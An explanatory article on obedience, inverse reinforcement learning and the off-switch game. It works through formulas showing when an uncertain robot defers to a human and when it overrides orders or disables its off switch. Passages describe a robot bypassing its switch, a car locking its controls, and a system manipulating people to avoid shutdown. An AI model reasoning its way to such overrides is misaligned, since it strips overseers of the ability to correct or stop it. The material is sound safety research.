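# Obedience and Preference Inference in Learning Robots

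## What does it mean for a robot to obey, or to act on inferred preferences?

Research on obedience in learning robots concerns machines that take orders from people and also learn from those orders what the people want. These roles can conflict, because a person may give an order that works against their own preferences, and a robot that has learned enough about those preferences may be able to tell. Researchers ask when the robot should obey anyway, and what the person gains or loses if it does something else. They use "robot" for any autonomous system that acts for a person, with or without a body. An order is any action the person tells the robot to take, including switching off.

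*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) begins with two cases about a self-driving car. In the first, the owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in the snow, and the car should let her. In the second, a child turns on the manual driving mode by accident, and the car should not hand over control. The car receives the same instruction in both cases, but the owner is more likely to be right than the child, so a rule that treats all orders alike will get one of the cases wrong.

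### Two policies

Milli and colleagues compare two policies, which are rules that fix what the robot does in every situation. One is blind obedience, in which the robot carries out whatever the human has just ordered. This robot needs no model of the human, and its results are exactly as good as the human's decisions.

The other robot treats orders as evidence. It estimates how much the human values various things, then picks the action that is best by that estimate, whether or not the human ordered it. Inferring someone's values from their actions or orders is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour. This robot may still follow orders most of the time, since most orders are sensible, but it does so because its estimate agrees with them.

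This robot maximises the human's reward, which is different from copying the human's tastes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and can learn that the person wants coffee. The robot should then help the person get coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

### Reward as a weighted sum, and a human who errs

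Milli and colleagues write the human's reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a)=\theta^{T}\phi(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of measurable features of taking that action, and $\theta$ is the list of weights the human puts on those features, called the reward parameters. The robot can see the features but not the weights.

Suppose a car can drive its passenger briskly or gently. The brisk ride scores 8 for speed and 4 for comfort, and the gentle ride scores 4 for speed and 8 for comfort. A passenger who puts a weight of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on comfort gets 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 from the brisk ride and 7 from the gentle one. For a passenger in a hurry, whose weights are reversed, the brisk ride is worth 7 and the gentle ride 5. In this example, the car only has to learn which pair of weights its passenger has.

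If passengers always ordered the ride they liked better, the car could simply obey. The usual way to model a person who sometimes slips is the noisily rational human, who picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(\text{order } a)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(a')/\beta\big)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the human. For a single choice it is just the reward, and in a longer task it also counts later reward. The number $\beta$ is the noise level. With $\beta = 2$, the passenger who prefers comfort orders the gentle ride with probability $e^{3.5}/(e^{3.5}+e^{2.5})$, or about 73%. With $\beta = 0.5$ she orders it 98% of the time. As $\beta$ falls towards zero she stops ordering the ride she likes less, and as it grows without limit she becomes equally likely to order either ride. She also makes fewer mistakes when the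 gap in value between the rides is larger. If the gentle ride were worth 6 points more to her instead of 2, she would order it 95% of the time even at $\beta = 2$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the use of this model in inverse reinforcement learning to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and Ziebart and others in 2008. The model is a convenience, and Milli and colleagues concede that humans are not truly noisily rational. It fits the child in the car poorly. Controlling a moving car is high-stakes, so at any modest noise level the formula makes the child's order very unlikely, yet nobody would be surprised to see a child press the button. The formula can account for this only if the child has a very large $\beta$, which would make the child's choices close to random about everything, including ice cream.

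### What the robot learns from orders

Before the first order, the robot has a prior, which is a probability for each set of weights the human might have. Suppose a car considers it equally likely that its passenger prefers comfort or is in a hurry, and assumes $\beta = 2$. The passenger orders a gentle ride. Someone who prefers comfort gives that order 73% of the time and someone in a hurry 27% of the time, so the order is about 2.7 times as probable if she prefers comfort. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio, which raises the car's probability that she prefers comfort from 50% to 73%. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is the starting point for the next order. A second gentle order raises the probability to 88%, and a third to 95%.

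The posterior narrows because the true weights, on average, make the human's orders more probable than rival weights do, and these small advantages multiply. It tends to narrow over many orders, but a single order can reverse this. If the passenger now asks for a brisk ride, the 95% drops back to 88%. How fast it narrows depends on the noise level. At $\beta = 0.5$, a single gentle order would have taken the car from 50% to 98%, while orders from a nearly random passenger would have taught it almost nothing. Real weights are continuous, so an actual posterior covers infinitely many combinations, but the updating works in the same way.

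At 88%, the car estimates an expected value of about 6.8 for the gentle ride and about 5.2 for the brisk ride. The passenger has just ordered the brisk ride. A blindly obedient car would speed up, while a car that acts on its estimate would override her and drive gently.

Whether it is right to do so depends on whether the passenger's priorities have changed, which the calculation does not include. The model holds the weights fixed from one order to the next, so the car has to treat the odd order as a mistake, even if the passenger loves comfort but is late for a train today.

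### Obedience and autonomy advantage

Two quantities describe how such a robot behaves. Milli and colleagues define obedience, $\mathcal{O}$, as the probability that the robot carries out the human's order, and autonomy advantage, $\Delta$, as the expected extra reward from the robot's own choice over the reward from carrying out the order:

$$\mathcal{O}=P(a_{\text{robot}}=a_{\text{order}}),\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a_{\text{robot}})-R(a_{\text{order}})\big]$$

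Suppose the car has learned with certainty that its passenger prefers comfort, so it always drives gently. She orders the gentle ride on 73% of trips, which makes the car's obedience 0.73. On the other 27%, it overrides her and gains her 2 points each time, for an average autonomy advantage of about 0.54 points over all trips. The blindly obedient car has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0.

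Whenever the robot does what the human ordered, the two rewards in the definition of $\Delta$ are the same and cancel. All of the advantage therefore comes from disobeying, so a robot with a positive autonomy advantage must have an obedience below 1. But an obedience below 1 does not guarantee a positive advantage. A car that is wrongly certain that the same passenger is in a hurry drives briskly every time. Its obedience is 0.27, and it leaves her about 1.46 points worse off per trip. The car calculates that she gains 1.46 points per trip, because it scores each ride with the wrong weights. The definition of $\Delta$ uses the human's true reward, which the robot never observes. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of a fallible human does better than a blindly obedient one, but this result depends heavily on the model being correct.

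### Two kinds of override

People use "override" for two different things. In the model of Milli and colleagues, the human gives an order first, and the robot updates its posterior on that order before acting. If the robot disobeys, it has already taken the human's opinion into account and found that other evidence outweighs it.

The robot can also act before the human can say anything. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that moves first and has three options. It can act at once in a way that bypasses human oversight, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can defer, announcing what it intends to do and waiting for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. A robot that takes the first option does not weigh the human's judgement, because it never finds out what that judgement is. Whether an uncertain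 robot does better by deferring depends on how error-prone it believes the human to be.

Their own example is a car that drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. This is close to the case of the child and the manual mode, but it is the other kind of override, in which the car prevents an order from arriving instead of ignoring one it has received. The difference would matter to the adult owner in the snow. If the car refuses to give her the wheel, she knows at once and can insist or try something else, but if it locked the controls before the trip, she may find out only when she needs them.

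Milli and colleagues' definition of obedience covers only the first kind. A car that locks its controls before every trip never disobeys an order to hand them over, because it never receives one.

Later formal work on shutdown therefore requires more than obedience. *Human Control* (2023) treats obedience as one of several conditions. The system must be certain to shut down if the human asks it to, and the human must also be vigilant and give the right instruction. Even a system that keeps the human vigilant and obeys every request to shut down can escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power.

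### Where the ideas came from

The idea that a machine should act on what its user means is older than the mathematics for it. Warren Teitelman introduced DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", into a Lisp programming system in 1968, according to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*. He described it in a paper for NATO's 1969 conference on software engineering, published in 1970. If a user typed PRETTYPRNT, DWIM ran the command PRETTYPRINT and reported the change. Each user set a "confidence factor". When DWIM's certainty was above one level, it made the correction and carried on. When it was below another, it asked and waited. In between, it announced the correction, paused for about a second, and went ahead unless the user objected. DWIM also had a rough model of human error. Teitelman (1972) explains in *Automated programmering* that fast typists swap letters more often than hunt-and-peck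 typists do, so DWIM was slower to diagnose a swap for a slow typist.

DWIM posed little risk, since it mostly acted after an error had already stopped the program, and users could undo its corrections. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter notes one exception, that a wrong correction could destroy data before the user could interrupt it, but says this had not yet happened. Hacker folklore includes such an incident, told in the Jargon File's entry *DWIM*. In the story, a programmer at Xerox PARC typed a command to delete his backup files. There were none, so DWIM assumed he meant all files and began deleting them. It had deleted about half a dozen when he stopped it.

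Work on corrigibility began from the opposite worry, that a capable system would resist correction. In a 2015 workshop report, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong called a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", in the words of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of the work. What counts as a correction therefore depends on the creators' opinion, not the system's. Researchers still build on this definition. Nayebi (2026) restates the 2015 requirements, the first being that the system shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it creates no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal.

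The off-switch game and the model of Milli and colleagues both draw on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework introduced in 2016. It is a two-player game in which the human knows the reward parameters, the robot does not, and both receive the human's reward. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming teaching or learning in as a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in the best pair of strategies using only the current state of the world and its posterior over the reward parameters, rather than the full history.

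A robot of this kind accepts correction because it is uncertain, and it may not always do so. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, contrast this route to corrigibility with two others, which make the robot indifferent to being shut down or make it behave as though shutdown will never happen. They note that an uncertain robot may ignore a shutdown command from a human who is likely to choose badly. Milli and colleagues treated this behaviour as a feature, while Carey (2018) treated it as a bug.

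## When does an uncertain robot let a fallible human switch it off?

A robot with no survival instinct can still have a reason to disable its off switch. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, it can't do that once it is off, so it does better by disabling the switch. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot instead wants whatever the human wants, but is unsure what that is. Whether it leaves the switch alone depends on how unsure it is and how often it expects the human to press the switch by mistake.

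### The moves and the payoffs

The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and the human gets a move only if the robot defers.

| Robot's move | Human's response | Payoff |
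|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | none | $U$ |
| Defer | allows the action | $U$ |
| Defer | switches the robot off | 0 |
| Switch itself off | none | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, so they share a goal and can disagree only about what $U$ is. Deferring is also binding, so if the human presses the switch, the robot turns off even if it disagrees with her decision.

By the robot's estimate, acting is worth the average of $U$, written $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and switching off is worth 0. The value of deferring depends on the human. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to defer, $D$, is the expected payoff from deferring minus the expected payoff from the better of the other two moves:

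$$D=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

When $D$ is positive, the robot leaves its switch working. When $D$ is negative, it acts at once if it thinks the action is good on average, and switches itself off if it thinks the action is bad on average.

### If the human never errs

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it with an assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Neth (2025) calculates the value of Rob's options in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which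 is more than 10, so Rob asks.

The same reasoning works for any belief Rob might have. A human who never errs allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so deferring always gives her the better of $U$ and 0. The incentive becomes

$$D=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}\;\ge\;0$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $D$ is never negative here, and is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even for a confident robot, but the incentive can be very small. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, which makes him 90% sure that Alice wants it. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is worth 0.5 more because it avoids the 10% of cases in which the booking would be worth −5 to her on average.

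The result requires the human's decision to depend on $U$. If the switch is triggered at random, for example by lightning, deferring is worth some fixed fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that treats the human as a source of random interruptions therefore gains nothing by deferring to her, and is at best indifferent to the switch. Soares, Fallenstein and others found the same limit in 2015 when they tried to adjust a robot's goal so that it would accept shutdown.

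Neth argues that even an uncertain robot might not defer, partly because it might not value information. I. J. Good's standard 1967 proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to know something, because the evidence might mislead it. A robot could also reasonably doubt its own updating, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

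This objection has little force against the theorem. When Alice never errs, asking her gives her at least as much as any other move, whatever the hotel is worth, so a cautious Rob has no reason to avoid it. Rob also has no belief to update, because Alice's answer settles the matter. Neth's second reason, that Rob may mistake Alice's yes for a no or her no for a yes, is more damaging. If Rob mishears 2% of her answers in the case where he is 90% sure, asking is worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 39.68, which is less than the 40 he expects from booking at once. An error rate of about 1.2% cancels the benefit of asking.

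### If the robot is certain and the human is not reliable

From the robot's side, a human who answers correctly but is misheard 2% of the time is the same as one who errs 2% of the time. The simplest case is a robot that believes it knows $U$ exactly. Its incentive to defer is then

$$D=\begin{cases}-U\,\big(1-\pi(U)\big) & \text{if } U\ge 0\\[2pt] \;\;\,U\,\pi(U) & \text{if } U<0\end{cases}$$

Neither line can be positive. If the action is worth 2 and the human stops it 10% of the time, deferring loses 0.2 points on average. If the action is worth −2 and she lets it through 10% of the time, deferring loses 0.2 points on average compared with switching off. The robot breaks even only if the human makes no mistakes. The equation printed in the paper has these two cases swapped. That version would make deferring beneficial almost everywhere, which contradicts the corollary it is supposed to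 prove.

An uncertain robot has to weigh the human's mistakes against its own mistakes that she would catch. A robot that has no uncertainty expects to learn nothing from her, so it expects her to add only mistakes.

### Weighing the human's mistakes against the robot's

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out this trade-off for a robot whose belief about $U$ is Gaussian, meaning a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The mean is the robot's best estimate of what the action is worth, and the variance measures how unsure it is. Their theorem is

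$$D=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

The second term is the loss from deferring. $C$ is the event that the human corrects the robot by doing the opposite of what it would have done by itself. She presses the switch when the robot thinks the action is good, or lets it go ahead when it thinks the action is bad. If these corrections were random, each would lose $|\mu|$ on average, so the term is $|\mu|$ times the probability of a correction.

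The first term is the benefit, which is the average slope of the human's decision multiplied by the variance of the robot's belief about $U$. The slope, $\pi'(U)$, is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and the theorem averages it over the robot's belief. A steep slope means that her decisions depend strongly on the value. The variance matters because her response to the value is only useful to a robot that does not already know it.

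The formula follows from a standard identity. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\pi(U),U\big)$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu$ leaves the covariance minus $\mu$ times the probability of a press. If $\mu$ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and this leaves the covariance minus $|\mu|$ times the probability that she allows the action. These results hold for any shape of the robot's belief. The Gaussian assumption only lets us write the covariance as $\sigma^2$ times the average slope.

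The theorem also covers a human who is, on average, more likely to press the switch when the action is better. In that case the average slope is negative, and the robot should never defer to her.

For a noisily rational human, who errs less often when more is at stake, the probability of allowing the action is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

This is the earlier formula for noisy choice applied to two options worth $U$ and 0, with $\beta$ as the noise level. Its average slope is $\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]/\beta$. The slope is small if the human is predictable, since a robot that already knows her answer learns nothing from it. It is also small if $\beta$ is large, because her answer then depends little on $U$.

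A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool is a case of low variance and high noise. Suppose the car estimates that finishing the trip is worth 10, with a variance of 4, and that the toddler has $\beta = 20$. The toddler would press a big red button about 38% of the time, so the second term is about 3.8, while the first is about 0.05. The toddler would lose nearly 4 of the 10 points if the car deferred, so the car does better without the button. The argument depends on the passenger's judgement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

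### The exact switching point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the boundary between deferring and not deferring for a noisily rational human, but they do not write it as an equation. It has a short form. Deferring is better if and only if

$$\sigma^2>2\beta|\mu|$$

To see why, suppose $\mu$ is positive, so the robot is choosing between acting and deferring. The two choices lead to different results only if the human presses the switch. Her press loses $u$ points if the action was worth $+u$ and saves $u$ points if it was worth $-u$. The better choice therefore depends on which value is more likely, given that she has pressed.

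Before any press, a Gaussian belief with mean $\mu$ favours $+u$ over $-u$. The ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p(+u)}{p(-u)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(u+\mu)^2-(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(\frac{2\mu u}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A press is evidence on the other side. The noisily rational human stops an action worth $-u$ more often than one worth $+u$, by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\pi(-u)}{1-\pi(+u)}=\frac{1+e^{u/\beta}}{1+e^{-u/\beta}}=e^{u/\beta}$$

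The prior log odds of $+u$ over $-u$ are $2\mu u/\sigma^2$, and the press lowers them by $u/\beta$. The press outweighs the prior when $u/\beta > 2\mu u/\sigma^2$, which simplifies to $\sigma^2 > 2\beta\mu$. This condition does not depend on $u$, so if the press is more likely to have prevented harm than benefit at one size of $u$, the same is true at every size, and likewise if benefit is more likely. The sum over all sizes therefore has the same sign as each term. When $\mu$ is negative, the same argument applies to the human's permission instead of her press, with $|\mu|$ in place of $\mu$. When $\mu$ is zero, the robot always defers, as long as it has any uncertainty and the human is not completely random.

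The robot therefore defers exactly when a press would change its mind about the action. If it would still think the action was good after seeing her press the switch, it has no reason to give her a working one. In this model, a robot that received the same order first and could choose whether to follow it would disobey under the same conditions, although to the human, disobeying an order looks very different from withholding a working switch. Deferring can have a negative value only because a press is binding, since a robot that could listen and then ignore her would lose nothing by listening.

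The cancellation depends on combining a Gaussian belief with this particular noise formula. With another model of human error, a press might outweigh the prior for large harms but not for small ones, and the switching point would no longer reduce to such a simple rule.

### A robot that learns before it acts

Suppose a robot starts with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and the human's noise level is 0.6. This human makes the wrong call about 16% of the time when 1 point is at stake, and less than 1% of the time when 3 points are. The robot defers because its variance of 4 is above the threshold of 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2.

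Suppose the robot can also take readings of $U$ from another source, such as records of earlier bookings. Each reading equals the true value plus an independent Gaussian error with variance 4. To keep the mean fixed, suppose the readings average 1 at every stage. By Bayes' rule, the variance after $n$ readings is $4/(n+1)$, while the threshold stays at 1.2.

| Readings taken | Variance | $D$ if the human never errs | $D$ if $\beta=0.6$ | Best move if $\beta=0.6$ |
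|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | defer |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | defer |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.02 | defer |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.08 | −0.03 | act |

The robot defers through the first two readings and acts alone after the third. The theorem's two terms both shrink over the three readings. The benefit from the human's sensitivity to value falls from 0.64 points to 0.22, while the loss from her corrections falls only from 0.33 to 0.24. Her noise level stays the same, but she has fewer of the robot's mistakes left to catch. The robot also expects her to err slightly more often, about 18% of the time instead of 14%, because more of the values it still considers likely are close to zero, where she errs most.

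The robot defers for longer to a more reliable human. At $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.2. The variance falls to exactly 0.2 after 19 readings, when the robot is indifferent between deferring and acting alone, and it acts alone from the twentieth. In this example the number of readings needed is roughly 2 divided by $\beta$, so halving the human's noise about doubles the time for which the robot defers. The robot defers forever only if the human's noise level is zero, because only then is the threshold zero.

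The threshold also rises with the mean, so the better an action looks, the more uncertain the robot can be and still act without asking. If the prior mean and the readings had all been 3 instead of 1, the threshold would have been 3.6, and the robot would have stopped deferring after a single reading. Acting without asking is reasonable if the action is as good as it looks, but more worrying if the robot's estimate is wrong. The rule $\sigma^2 > 2\beta|\mu|$ depends only on the robot's beliefs, not on the action's true value or how error-prone the human really is.

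The rule determines whether the robot expects to gain or lose by deferring, but the amount can be tiny. After the third reading, the robot bypasses the human for an expected gain of 0.03 points on an action worth about 1 point. A penalty of more than 0.03 points for disabling the switch would keep it deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such a penalty out of the game but mention it as a natural extension. A designer could also keep the robot deferring by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, though that makes the robot less useful.

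### Other ways of learning what the human wants

In the original game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the result can change if the robot has other sources of information, because it may want to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide. In the example above, the robot initially estimates that deferring at once is worth 1.31 points. Suppose it could instead disable its switch, take free readings, and then either act or switch itself off. By its estimate, that plan is worth 1.30 points with three readings and 1.32 with four, so four readings are enough to make it slightly better than deferring.

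If the robot can gather its information while the switch still works, it has no need to disable the switch. The danger arises when it expects someone to switch it off before it has finished. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for deference: the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated, the human's interventions are rational enough to be informative, and the robot has no other sources of information. The third is probably the hardest to arrange in practice, since most useful robots can learn about people in many ways.

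The game also has only one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to a series of decisions, in each of which an AI system either acts autonomously or asks for oversight, and includes the original game as a special case. The system asks because the rewards it has learned make asking worthwhile in risky situations, and unlike the robot in the original game, it need not have any built-in uncertainty about the human's goals.

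### Dropping the bell curve

The rule $\sigma^2 > 2\beta|\mu|$ depends on a Gaussian belief and a noisily rational human. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) consider both assumptions typically unrealistic and try to do without them. They also object that a human who makes random mistakes is not a proper player in game theory, which assumes that players are rational.

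They move the randomness to a third player, Nature, which first draws the value of the action and then the human's type. One type wants what is good for her, and the other wants the exact opposite. Each type pursues its goal perfectly, but the robot cannot tell which one it faces. From the outside, her behavior looks the same as that of a human who picks the better option with some probability and otherwise the worse one.

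The robot then needs only five numbers. They are the probability $p^+$ that the action is good, the average value $e^+$ of a good action, the average value $e^-$ of a bad one (which is negative), and the probabilities $r^+$ and $r^-$ that the human decides correctly when the action is good and when it is bad. Writing $p^-$ for $1-p^+$, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{act: } p^+e^+ + p^-e^-\qquad\quad \text{defer: } p^+r^+e^+ + p^-(1-r^-)\,e^-$$

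Acting beats deferring when the difference is positive:

$$p^+(1-r^+)\,e^+ + p^-r^-e^->0$$

The first part is the value of the good actions that the human would wrongly stop. The second part, which is negative, is the harm that she would rightly prevent. These forms correct a misprint that appears in both the paper's main theorem and the corollary that follows it. A line in the theorem's proof has the right probability.

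When the formula is applied to the first version of Rob and the hotel, good outcomes contribute 0.6 × 30 = 18 and bad ones 0.4 × (−20) = −8. If Alice is right with the same probability $r$ in both cases, Rob should ask her when $8r > 18(1-r)$, which means she is right more than about 69% of the time. In the version where Rob is 90% sure, she has to be right about 98.8% of the time, the same break-even point as for the misheard answers. So an assistant that is fairly sure of itself will stop asking people who are nearly always right, and this does not depend on any bell curve.

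In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon criticise this model because its irrational human minimises her own utility, which they find counterintuitive. They also call this assumption unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The assumption is unrealistic if taken literally, since people who press the wrong button are rarely trying to harm themselves. It matters less as a description of behaviour, because when there are only two options, choosing the worse one has the same result whether it is done by accident or on purpose.

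Contrary to what Wängberg and colleagues claim, five numbers are not enough for every pattern of human error. They are enough only if the chance of an error does not depend on how good or bad the action is. Someone who aims for the worse option meets this condition, because she picks it just as readily when the result is a disaster as when it hardly matters. A noisily rational human breaks it, because most of her errors are about things that matter little.

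This can reverse the robot's decision. For the robot in the table after one reading (mean 1, variance 2) and a human with $\beta = 0.6$, the exact calculation favours deferring by 0.10 points, but the five-number formula favours acting by about 0.02. The formula subtracts the average value of a good action, about 1.6 points, for every good action the human wrongly stops, but the ones she stops are worth only about 0.7 on average. It also underestimates how much harm she prevents, since the harms she misses are mostly small. A robot that used the formula would therefore stop deferring too early.

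Benavoli and colleagues also object that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns what the human wants. In their version, the robot first estimates the human's utility from a set of choices she sends it, then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. Her choices contain Gaussian noise, so she errs mainly when two options are close in value. As in the original paper, a robot facing a perfectly rational human never has a reason to disable the switch, and a robot facing a fallible one defers only if it is uncertain. In their simulations, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utility never deferred.

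In another version of the model, the human's errors are not random. She chooses correctly when two options differ in utility by more than some limit, and cannot tell them apart when they differ by less. Even a robot that knows her utility exactly has no reason to bypass her on decisions above the limit, because she will get them right. Deferring makes the robot do worse only when the options are too close for her to tell apart. How soon a confident robot stops deferring therefore depends on the kind of mistakes it expects as well as on their number.

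## Why does obedience fall as the robot learns from orders?

In the off-switch game, a robot that learned from old bookings eventually stopped deferring. In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot learns only from the human's orders, so each order helps it judge the next.

### How a round works

The general model is a supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. Here, the robot can't see the human's reward parameters. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot updates its posterior over those parameters before choosing its own action. Her orders depend only on the current situation and her reward parameters, so she doesn't change how she gives orders after the robot overrides her.

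For their theorems, Milli and colleagues assume that each situation is independent of the one before it and of what the robot did. A bad choice therefore leaves the human worse off only in that round. The robot also can't gain by trying an action to see how the human responds, because the next order will be just as informative whatever the robot does now. It only has to pick the action that looks best in the current round.

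### A passenger who is right 80% of the time

For example, a car passenger might always value one type of ride, gentle or brisk, 2 points more than the other. With a noise level of about 1.44, she orders the ride she prefers 80% of the time. The car initially assigns equal probability to each preference.

Each gentle order multiplies the odds that she prefers comfort by 4, and each brisk order divides them by 4. Only the difference between the number of gentle and brisk orders matters, so the car does best by following the majority of all her orders so far, including the current one. If the counts are tied, both rides look equally good and the car obeys.

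| Round | Obedience | Car picks the ride she prefers | Good overrides | Bad overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.840 | 0.896 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.102 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.814 | 0.942 | 0.164 | 0.022 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |

The car can't override the passenger in the first two rounds, because one earlier order can't outweigh the current one. In round 3, it overrides her if her first two orders agree and the third differs. Usually she was right twice and then made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. But she may instead have been wrong twice and then right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. In that case, the car overrides her correct order and drives the wrong way.

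The difference between the two, 0.096, is how much more often the car is right than she is. At 2 points a ride, the autonomy advantage in round 3 is about 0.19 points. One override in five is a mistake at this stage, which matches the car's posterior odds of 4 to 1 on the majority when the orders are split two to one.

Obedience rises to 0.891 in round 4 because the car obeys when the four orders are split two and two. It overrides her only if her first three orders all disagree with the new one. Obeying on ties doesn't make her worse off, because the car then has no reason to prefer either ride, and it is right just as often as in round 3. If it chose at random on ties instead, its obedience in round 4 would be 0.814, the same as in round 5.

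### On average, using the estimate never loses

The general version of this result is Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues. Let $h$ be everything the robot has seen up to and including the current order. The best action in round $n$ is

$$\pi_R^*(h)=\arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[\theta\mid h]^{T}\phi_n(a)$$

The robot averages the reward parameters over its posterior and picks the best action under those average weights. This maximizes expected reward because the reward is a weighted sum, so an action's expected reward equals its reward under the expected weights. By the theorem, this robot's autonomy advantage satisfies $\Delta_n\ge 0$ in every round, and is zero in every round only if the robot always obeys. The advantage is never negative because the ordered action is one of the robot's options, so the action it picks has at least as high an estimated reward. If the robot's model is correct, its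 estimates are right on average.

That average is taken over all the people the robot might be serving, weighted by its prior, so a particular person can still do worse than if the robot had obeyed. Suppose 95% of a car's passengers prefer comfort, and the car knows this. It starts with odds of 19 to 1 on comfort, and one brisk order lowers them only to 4.75 to 1, so on the first ride it drives gently whatever the passenger orders. Compared with obeying, this gains an average of 0.4 points for a passenger who prefers comfort and loses an average of 1.6 points for one in a hurry. Averaged over all passengers, the gain is 0.3 points, consistent with the theorem. But a passenger in a hurry has to give three more brisk orders than gentle ones before the car will drive briskly.

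Milli and colleagues prove that the advantage is positive when the human is fallible, but this result doesn't apply to each round separately. The car in the table gains nothing in its first two rounds.

### Obedience tends to the share of orders that are right

Theorem 2 describes where a learning robot ends up. It covers any robot that acts on an estimate $\hat\theta_n$ of the weights, provided that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it settles on the true weights as orders accumulate. Let $\mathcal{Q}_n$ be the probability that the human's order is optimal, and let $\bar\Delta_n$ be the largest possible advantage, which is the reward from the best action minus the reward from her order, on average. Then

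$$\mathcal{O}_n-\mathcal{Q}_n\to 0,\qquad \Delta_n-\bar\Delta_n\to 0$$

The proof separates the rounds in which the estimate is right from those in which it is wrong. When the estimate is right, the robot picks the best action, so it obeys her exactly when her order was optimal. (If several actions are equally good and she ordered one of them, the theorem assumes the robot picks hers.) When the estimate is wrong, the robot can lose only a limited amount, and the probability of a wrong estimate goes to zero.

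Even a robot that has learned everything therefore still obeys most of the time if most orders are good. The car in the table, for example, obeys on 80% of rides.

Milli and colleagues' condition requires the probability that the estimate exactly equals the true weights to approach 1. This works for a short list of candidates, such as the two kinds of passenger. If the weights are continuous, the estimate normally keeps getting closer without ever being exact. The robot's losses still shrink to zero, because a small error in the weights changes its choice only when two actions are almost equally good.

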